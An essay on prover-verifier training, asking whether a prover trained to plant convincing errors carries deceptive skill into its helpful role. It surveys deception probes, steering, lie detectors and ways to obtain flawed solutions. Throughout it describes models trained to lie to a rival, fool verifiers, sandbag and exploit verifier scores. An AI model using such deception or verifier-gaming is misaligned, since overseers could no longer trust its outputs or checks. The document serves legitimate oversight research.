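A persona that exists in the original weights is available under any prompt, so helpful and sneaky provers could share it. But planting errors need not involve a toxic persona. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it give more incorrect facts, whereas steering with a satire feature increased incorrect facts. Obviously wrong training answers activated features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong ones, which are closer to a late-round sneaky solution, activated a feature for understatement.

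Some of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, as provers are. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers in areas such as health and law, and it became misaligned in many of these areas. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

They also found that the toxic persona could become more active before behaviour changed. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. An internal comparison could therefore reveal leakage in a prover that behaves well under the helpful prompt. However, the models in these experiments had no prompt explaining the wrong answers, and such a prompt might stop training from strengthening a bad character. Measuring these features in a prover under both role prompts, before and after a round of training, would test this.

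### A model rewarded for lying to one listener

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) trains a model that is closer to a two-role prover. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model earns +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for telling a rival the opposite, and loses reward for doing otherwise. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes in every trial, so it can't learn to associate one letter with lying.

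Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to the rival in every trial that Jayabahu evaluated. He trained a probe to read the true bit from the ally trials and tested it on the rival trials. The AUC at the final layer was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. The model may have learned to hide the truth, or the probe may have learned to read the answer that earns reward instead of the true bit. The two are always the same in ally trials and opposite in rival trials, so a probe that reads the rewarded answer will rank the truth backwards.

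The problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing would also affect provers. A probe trained only on helpful solutions can't distinguish "correct" from "role-aligned", so its results on sneaky solutions could look like evidence of deception when they reflect only this ambiguity.

Jayabahu's probe trained on both kinds of trial, labelled by the true bit, reached an AUC of 1.000, so the true bit was still readable in the final layer while the model lied. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement.

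Being able to read the bit gave little control over the answers. Steering with the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in this model, although stronger steering had more effect in a Qwen model. The prompt also supplied the bit, whereas a prover has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem. Three attempts to teach the same two-faced policy with reinforcement learning failed when the model had to infer the bit.

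### Do deception probes transfer between kinds of lying?

A probe that recognises deception in general would make the two roles easier to compare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a promising candidate in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A prompt asks the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers insert the same factual statement as its answer in both cases. The probe learns to identify which prompt was used from activations on the answer, excluding the last five tokens so that it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

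This probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately performed badly on tests. But when Natarajan and colleagues tried the same recipe on Gemma-2-9B, it scored only 0.374 on lies that the model told under pressure about facts it knew. They trained 2,000 variants and found that the wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Using the best prompt for each of ten data sets raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose those prompts after seeing the results.

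When a prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Such a probe might flag a sneaky prover's correct solutions as deceptive for the same reason.

Role-play also causes trouble for lie-detecting probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes could tell the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones, but the true and false answers followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the AUC of the probe trained on honest and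 dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Many of the probes seemed to track whether an answer obeyed the prompt. One test used a prompt that asked for a sum in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer above the correct one, except one that often gave reversed results elsewhere. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included prompts demanding the wrong answer, with each answer labelled by whether it was true. It scored 1.000 on the brackets test and 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The same kind of training data would be essential for studying provers, because a prover in the sneaky role obeys its prompt by giving a wrong solution.

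Evidence on unprompted deception is mixed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. The cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of lie was 0.52 for made-up facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.011 by chance. A probe trained on unprompted lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones, while the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on unprompted ones.

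The steering results were stronger. When Luikham added the direction found from instructed lies, the model's fabrication score in the incentive scenarios rose from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Subtracting the direction found from unprompted lies lowered the score for instructed fabrication from 92.8 to 37.8. So the two kinds of lying share something that affects behaviour, at least in this model.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that lie detectors for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on unprompted deception. The incentive scenarios may produce more blatant lies, or the detectors may have learned to recognise the instruction. In either case, a probe that recognises sneaky solutions could easily miss the same skill when the helpful prover uses it.

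The two roles could share features even if a probe trained on one failed to transfer to the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance, at about 0.55, when models changed their answers to please a user. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study worked well on each. They conclude that models have both general and specialised directions, and that training on one kind may miss the general one.

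They also found that the plain cosine between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in transfer, while a cosine that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most explained 98%. A comparison of the helpful and sneaky roles should report both.

### Four explanations for one signal

Suppose a probe finds a direction that is active whenever the sneaky prover writes a convincing wrong solution. The direction might track any of four properties: the answer is wrong, the prompt asked for an error, the model is playing a part, or the error is meant to escape the reader's notice. Only the last reflects a skill that would worry a developer if it appeared in the helpful role.

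A model's activations can contain a signal of error even when the model wasn't asked to give a wrong answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on a model's activations separated correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used only the text. Steering against that signal improved accuracy by at most 4%. A probe trained on sneaky solutions might detect the same signal in the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes, without revealing anything about deception.

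The sneaky prover's convincing error has all four properties. Every other example below lacks at least one, so we can distinguish between the explanations by comparing the examples.

| Solution | Wrong answer | Prompt asks for an error | Playing a part | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky prover's convincing error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original model's ordinary mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
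| Obvious error that a teacher requested for pupils to find | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Answer from a character who believes false arithmetic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sneaky prover's correct solution | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helpful prover's convincing mistake | Yes | No | No | Unknown |

The test has to fill in the last row. "Meant to mislead" is shorthand for an error that the model produces because readers or verifiers tend to miss it.

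*Did you lie?* (2026) contains another useful design, a "Maths Sandbagger". The prompt tells a model to include a plausible mistake when answering mathematics questions in English, but to do its best in any other language. The instruction stays the same whether the model errs or not, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the instruction. It could still detect the language, so researchers would have to vary which language triggers the errors. Unlike the sneaky prover, the model has private reasoning, where it plans its mistakes.

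A direction that seems to detect deception can also be responding to wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied directions that separate honest characters from deceptive ones, using models that sometimes denied knowing an answer they did know. Adding characters who feign ignorance improved detection, but mainly because the new direction responded to the words of a denial. In a test where every lie and every honest reply was the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," the main character-based directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen.

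Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the identically worded lies and honest denials clearly on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The decoupled game could supply similar examples for provers, since its faithful and sneaky translators sometimes write nearly identical defences of a wrong answer.

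### A test that could tell them apart

The test would need the original model and two provers fine-tuned from it, one trained in both roles and one trained only in the helpful role. The helpful-only prover is a control for changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of role. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that training on wrong answers produced a direction that a probe could read easily, but that training on unrelated data also produced a fairly strong one. Researchers who compared the two-role prover only with the original model could therefore mistake the effects of training for deception.

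The test has five steps:

1. Collect solutions from each model, and sort them by role, correctness and verifier score.
2. Train one probe to separate the sneaky prover's convincing errors from the comparison examples in the table above, leaving out the helpful prover's mistakes.
3. Freeze the probe and apply it to the helpful prover's convincing mistakes. Compare the results with honest mistakes from the other two models that received similar verifier scores.
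4. Remove the probe's direction from the activations while the jointly trained prover writes, and measure accuracy and verifier scores in both roles.
5. Add the direction under the helpful prompt, and see whether convincing wrong solutions appear.

Freezing the probe in step 3 avoids a problem that Jayabahu demonstrated with prompted Llama-3.1-8B. A probe retrained for the prompt being tested scored 0.080 on lies, while a probe carried over unchanged from another prompt scored 0.986 on the same lies. Both were perfect on truthful contexts. Training a new probe for each role could therefore create a difference between the roles that isn't in the model.

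The researchers should also repeat step 3 with the same neutral prompt before every solution, so that the role prompt can't give away the answer. That changes the activations, because the model wrote the solutions under different prompts. A signal that appears in both versions would be more convincing than a signal in only one.

The groups of mistakes have to be large enough to compare. With 100 in each group, a probe that couldn't distinguish them would still give AUCs between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples. As a further check, Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same examples and treated a result as meaningful only if it fell outside the range of most of the random scores.

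Step 4 removes, or ablates, a direction d of length 1 by replacing each set of activations h with

h′ = h − (h · d)d

For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The rest of the activations stay the same, so any change in the solutions must come from removing that direction. The verifier has to stay frozen, or its scores could change for other reasons.

| Probe on the helpful prover's convincing mistakes | Effect of removing the direction | Likely meaning |
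|---|---|---|
| Higher than on honest mistakes | Errors become less convincing in both roles | The helpful role uses a skill from the sneaky role, so there is leakage |
| Same as on honest mistakes, and low | Only sneaky errors become less convincing | The skill is inactive under the helpful prompt |
| Same as on honest mistakes, and low | Correct and wrong solutions become less convincing in both roles | The roles share general mathematical or writing ability |
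| Same as on honest mistakes, and high | Any | The probe still tracks wrong answers, so step 2 failed |
| Higher than on honest mistakes | None | The model doesn't use the direction, or has others that do the same job |

The first result would be strongest if the helpful-only prover's mistakes scored low. If they scored high too, the helpful prover may have learned to exploit the verifier without the sneaky role. If removing the direction made the helpful prover more accurate late in a round, leakage would explain at least part of any fall in accuracy caused by weight sharing.

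The second result needs step 5, because a skill can be present but inactive. If adding the direction under the helpful prompt turned correct solutions into convincing errors, the shared weights would contain a skill that is inactive under that prompt. The same direction should also be added to the original model. If it worked equally well there, training would have added little to an ability the model already had. Luikham's steering results make that plausible, since a direction found from instructed lies also made the model fabricate without being told to.

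If step 4 changes nothing, the result will be hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues found several separate directions that all carried general information about truth, so the model may still use the others after one is removed. Researchers could remove directions one at a time until a new probe can no longer find the signal, but each removal increases the risk of damaging the model's mathematical ability. They should therefore check that removing the same number of random directions leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

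Rank-1 adapters like those in the 2024 experiment would allow a simpler measurement. Such an adapter adds the product of two lists of numbers, u and v, to a weight matrix. For an input x, this adds (v · x)u to the matrix's output, so in both roles the adapter can change the output only along u. The prompt and the text determine the size and sign of the change. If v · x averages +1 under the helpful prompt and −2 under the sneaky one, the adapter acts as a switch between the roles. If it averages about +1 under both, the adapter makes the same change in both roles.

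The roles share u because of the adapter's design, so this wouldn't show that they share a deceptive skill. But researchers could set v · x to zero for one adapter at a time and see which role's solutions change. That would show which parts of the training affect both roles and leave fewer directions to examine in the five-step test.

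## Can the verifier be trained without a sneaky prover?

If nobody had trained a prover to deceive, researchers would have much less reason to search it for a deceptive skill. The verifier usually needs flawed solutions to learn from, but a developer can get them by collecting a model's ordinary mistakes, rewarding a model only for convincing the verifier, paying people to plant errors, prompting a model, without further training, to defend wrong answers, or adding noise to good material. For some problems, an exact checker makes flawed examples unnecessary.

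### A model's own mistakes

The easiest way to get flawed solutions is to collect the mistakes a model makes when it is trying to be right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained verifiers this way on GSM, the word problems that the 2024 experiment later used. They fine-tuned a generator, the model that writes solutions, for only two passes through 7,500 training problems, because further training made its solutions less varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the team labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. They trained a separate verifier on these 750,000 labelled solutions.

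At test time, the generator writes 100 solutions to a new problem and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. This improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

The first round of the 2024 training used the same kind of data, since its verifier learned only from the original model's attempts. This method doesn't steer the generator towards mistakes the verifier would miss. The verifier trains on the errors the generator happens to make and can learn whatever separates them from the generator's correct solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suggest that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics suited to one generator's solutions.

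Their results also show how such a verifier fails. Accuracy rose as the generator wrote more candidates per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. Suppose the verifier scores one in 1,000 wrong solutions above every correct one. Among 100 wrong candidates, the chance of at least one such solution is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, and among 1,000 it is about 63%. Extra candidates help at first because they make a correct solution more likely to appear, but they also make it more likely that a wrong one will fool the verifier. A prover trained against the verifier finds such wrong solutions far more efficiently.

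The sneaky-only attacks in the 2024 work support this, since they fooled the larger verifier only in the first round, when the only mistakes it had been trained on were ordinary ones. The comparison is imperfect because the later verifiers were also trained on more varied solutions from the helpful prover.

Ordinary mistakes also become rare as the model improves. A model that is right 99% of the time makes about one mistake in 100 attempts, and none on many problems. A developer could sample from a weaker model instead, but its errors would probably be cruder.

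With enough sampling, a strong model will produce subtle mistakes without any training to deceive. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) sampled many solutions to hard competition programming problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from each pair without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and comments from a model trained to find bugs did not significantly improve it.

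### Rewarding only the verifier's score

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version of their training with no sneaky role. They call it iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The prover has a single role, and its reward is the verifier's score:

R = V(x, z)

Each round starts with a freshly trained verifier. The prover trains against it until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers are right. The team then samples solutions from checkpoints throughout the prover's training, including checkpoints from before the prover began to exploit the verifier. The team balances correct and incorrect solutions and adds them to the next verifier's training data.

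This prover's reward depends on the verifier's score, not on whether its answer is correct. It isn't instructed to be wrong, but it starts giving wrong answers once they become the easiest way to raise the score. Like a sneaky prover, it adapts to the current verifier. The team still needs known answers to label the verifier's data and to decide when to stop training.

The theorem behind the 2024 game doesn't cover this version. The prover gets the same reward for a wrong solution as for a right one with the same score, which breaks the rule that alignment comes first. Suppose a verifier gives one correct solution a score of 1, one particular wrong solution 0.9 and everything else 0. The prover does best by writing the correct solution, the verifier's loss on it is zero, and neither player can improve. But the wrong solution still has a high score and never appears in training. A sneaky prover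 would find it, because it isn't allowed to write the correct one.

Whether the gap matters depends on how the developer uses the verifier. If the verifier only picks the best of several solutions, it will still pick the correct one. If it has to accept or reject a single solution from an unknown source, a score of 0.9 may be enough for acceptance.

Iterative goodharting made the verifiers somewhat more robust. The number of steps the prover needed before its accuracy collapsed generally rose over the rounds, though it fell back somewhat for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with between three-thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's compute gained most. When the team attacked two of the verifier sizes with provers trained on the SRC and CGC rewards, robustness increased over the rounds in some cases but not all. One of these verifiers also got better at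 picking a correct solution from a balanced set.

The human results were less encouraging, as contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly when they judged solutions from three rounds of this training. This result comes from the flawed pilot study, which also used a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Verifiers of that size gained relatively little from iterative goodharting. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack enough evidence that the method improves legibility for people. Their two-role training did improve human accuracy with a verifier of that size, but that was in the better-designed main study, so the two results can't be compared directly.

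A prover trained without the sneaky role still has an incentive to mislead. In two-role training, the reward mostly favours convincing errors under the sneaky prompt and correct answers under the helpful one. With only the ordinary prompt, a convincing error earns as much as an equally convincing correct answer. By the end of a round, the model is usually wrong and scores highly. A developer could release a checkpoint from before accuracy collapsed, but would have to know when the collapse began.

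### People who plant errors

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained their bug-finding model, CriticGPT, mostly on errors that people planted. CriticGPT is a critic, so it writes comments on an answer's flaws, whereas a verifier scores the answer. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in code review.

The contractors also tested each bug on a current critic. They were meant to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this. The rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, for the researchers as well as the critics. The team replaced the critic twice while collecting data, so the bugs adapted to the critics, but over months instead of training steps.

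Next, each contractor ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own bug description. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic against it with PPO. The resulting critics caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors. On natural bugs, which raters spotted in ordinary ChatGPT answers, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

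In an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters, critics trained without planted bugs did far worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect that planted bugs help more because they are known in advance than because they are difficult. Raters often disagree about which of two critiques is better, but they agree much more when they know what the bug is and can see whether each critique mentions it.

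Planting therefore works without known answers, because whoever plants a flaw knows where it is. This helps with open-ended work, where human labels can miss many flaws. The team showed contractors answers that an earlier rater had called flawless but in which the critic had reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

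The main drawback of training on planted errors is that they differ from the ones models make. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than natural ones. CriticGPT had a larger advantage over ordinary ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to overlook many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Some of the skill did transfer, since on natural bugs CriticGPT still found more problems and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

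McAleese and colleagues suggest training a model to plant subtle errors, which they expect to look more like a model's usual output. Kirchner and colleagues propose using their sneaky prover for this. As trained, it would supply flawed solutions without the bug descriptions that the contractors provided, which helped raters agree. It is prompted not to point out the flaw, and its reward doesn't depend on knowing where the flaw is. A developer could ask it for a separate description, but would then have to check that description.

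### Deceivers that are only prompted

A capable model can argue for a wrong answer without being trained to do so. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The verifier in that test was fixed, but the same prompts could generate examples for training one.

In the same paper, Sonnet gave a wrong first answer to 47 of the test's 198 science questions without being instructed to deceive, and the verifier accepted seven of those answers unchanged.

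| Why the answer was wrong | Questions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to defend a wrong answer | 198 | 12 (6.1%) |
| The same, with more about the verifier | 198 | 18 (9.1%) |
| Sincere mistake | 47 | 7 (14.9%) |

The sincere mistakes were not necessarily more persuasive, because Sonnet made them on questions it found hard, which Haiku probably found hard too, while the deceptive runs included all the easy questions. Seven cases are also too few for a firm comparison. But these results give no evidence that prompting alone gives a verifier harder examples than ordinary errors do.

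On harder material, the verifier was weak enough that ordinary errors were a serious problem even without an adversary. With the same pair of models, Haiku ended up accepting 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of its right ones on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions.

The prompted prover can respond to objections within a conversation, but it learns nothing from one conversation to the next. A verifier trained on its arguments could learn to reject its usual kinds of argument, and then nothing would push the prover to find new ones. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit in red-teaming, where a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks stayed much easier to attack than the self-play version. Generating examples this way would also require known answers, at least with the prompts in this test, which supplied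 them.

### Ordinary failures, with noise added

In the question-answering system that Park and colleagues trained, the generator also acts as a verifier, because it can decline to answer when it judges the searcher's documents insufficient. Training rewards it for answering correctly when the documents are sufficient and for declining when they aren't. An automatic check determines whether they are sufficient by looking for the known answer in them.

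The generator's examples of bad evidence come from the searcher's ordinary failures. These change as the searcher improves, but training doesn't reward the searcher for making them convincing. It earns reward only if the documents are sufficient and the generator accepts them. Park and colleagues place their work alongside other systems that train a verifier or critic together with the model it judges, including ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking from 2025.

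The team was mainly concerned that the generator would decline too often, because declining on bad evidence is an easier way to earn reward than answering from good evidence, which also requires getting the answer right. They therefore added irrelevant or loosely related documents to sets that contained enough to answer the question. Training without these noisy examples lowered average accuracy on seven question sets by 2.6 percentage points, from 47.2%.

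They explicitly describe the noise as a cheap replacement for a sneaky agent, and analyse a small game to explain it. The generator chooses a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and accepts evidence whose difficulty is at most θ. A helpful searcher supplies the easiest sufficient evidence, and a sneaky one supplies the hardest. Apart from a constant, the generator's reward is

α(1 − θ) + γc if θ = 1, and α(1 − θ) otherwise,

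where α is the weight on insufficient evidence, γ is the weight on hard but sufficient evidence, and c is the chance of answering correctly from the hardest evidence. Only θ = 0 and θ = 1 can be best. With α = 0.3 and c = 0.5, a weight of γ = 0.4 makes γc equal to 0.2, so the generator does best by accepting only the easiest evidence. If γ rises to 0.8, γc is 0.4 and the generator does best by accepting everything.

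"Everything" includes insufficient evidence, which shows that this sneaky agent differs from the one in the mathematics game. This agent presents good evidence that looks bad, which trains the verifier not to reject too much. In interactive-proof terms, the noise protects completeness but not soundness.

The equivalent for soundness would be to corrupt correct solutions at random, for example by changing one number. Such errors are easy to produce, but most would also be easy to catch. If a random edit changes 2.875 to 3.25, the following lines still use the old number. The error in the sneaky prover's paint solution was harder to catch because every later step was consistent with the wrong division.

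### Exact checkers

A verifier that can't accept a false claim doesn't need to train on flawed examples. A proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules, comes close to being such a verifier. Its check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what reward they were trained on.

Some randomised checks offer a similar guarantee with a known error rate. Suppose a model claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and compares it with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so five independent checks would accept a wrong C at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%. In a worked example, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also accounts for human error. Under its assumptions about effort and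 reliability, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, while one full multiplication by hand with the same total effort could accept one up to 6.2% of the time.

The same paper describes self-proving models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions a trained model about each answer it gives. The verifier has to be sound against every prover, so training it doesn't require a sneaky one. Fixed checkers can also replace known answers in other training setups. For example, a proof assistant could automatically label a model's failed proofs, which could then be used to train a less formal verifier.

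Most claims aren't in a form that a formal proof checker accepts. Somebody has to translate them into formal theorems, which may not match the original meaning. A proof that passes may also be very hard for a person to read, so formal checking can provide trust in the result without the legibility that the 2024 training was meant to produce.

### How the methods compare

| Source of flawed solutions | Adapts to the verifier? | Needs known answers? | How subtle are the errors? | Is the deployed model trained to deceive? |
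|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own mistakes | No | Yes, to label them | Mixed, but heavy sampling can find subtle ones | No |
| Iterative goodharting | Yes | Yes, to label the verifier's data | Whatever the current verifier overlooks | Not by instruction, but it earns reward for convincing errors |
| People planting errors | Yes, slowly | No | Harder for people to spot than natural bugs | No |
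| Prompted deceiver | Only within a conversation | Yes, in the one test | Verifier accepted 6% to 9% | No |
| Ordinary search failures, plus noise | The failures change with the searcher, and the noise doesn't | Yes | Noise makes good evidence look bad, not the reverse | No |
| Exact checker | No need | No | No examples needed | No |
| Sneaky prover with shared weights | Yes | Yes | Subtler over the rounds, on average | Yes, under one prompt |
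| Sneaky prover with separate weights | Yes | Yes | Probably similar | No, if the developer discards it |

### The case for a trained sneaky prover

A trained sneaky prover searches for the current verifier's weak points and has to produce wrong answers. No other source in the table does both at computer speed. Iterative goodharting comes closest, but its prover may never produce wrong solutions that score slightly below a correct one. People who plant errors have to write wrong answers that get past a critic, but they are slow and expensive.

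A sneaky prover also keeps supplying errors as it improves. A better mathematician makes fewer mistakes by accident but can probably plant them more skilfully. The verifier's training data can therefore get harder as the prover becomes more capable, which is when people will most need the verifier.

Theory favours it too, since the soundness proofs for both the 2024 game and Kim and Lee's decoupled version depend on a sneaky player.

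This argument is strongest when the verifier will face optimisation after training, for instance as the reward for another model or as the judge of thousands of candidates. If the verifier only ranks a few solutions from a model that wasn't trained against it, training on ordinary mistakes may be enough, as the 2021 results suggest.

### The case against, and how far a separate model answers it

The obvious objection to using a sneaky prover is that it trains a model to mislead its verifier. If the same weights serve users, the developer has to show that the model misleads only when prompted to be sneaky, and no one has yet shown this for a prover.

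Another drawback, suggested by the work on CriticGPT, is that a verifier trained mainly on an adversary's errors may become good at catching those and neglect the ordinary errors it will meet in normal use. Kirchner and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the original model's solutions in the verifier's training data, though their share shrinks as later provers add theirs. The sneaky prover also needs problems with known answers, so it can't replace people planting errors on open-ended tasks.

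A developer can address the first objection by making the sneaky prover a separate model or adapter and deleting it after it has generated the verifier's training data. In joint training, each role gets about half the problems, so two provers needn't process more problems in total than one.

Two risks remain after the deletion. One is that the helpful prover could still learn to exploit the verifier by itself.

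The other risk is that the verifier learns to write deceptive solutions and keeps that skill after the sneaky prover is discarded. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on two tasks at once, which *V-STaR* (2024) describes as predicting whether a solution is correct and predicting the solution's text from the problem. The second task improved the verifier, but if the data included sneaky solutions, it would also teach the verifier to write them. Developers who want no deceptive skill in any model they keep should train the verifier only to score sneaky solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues did.
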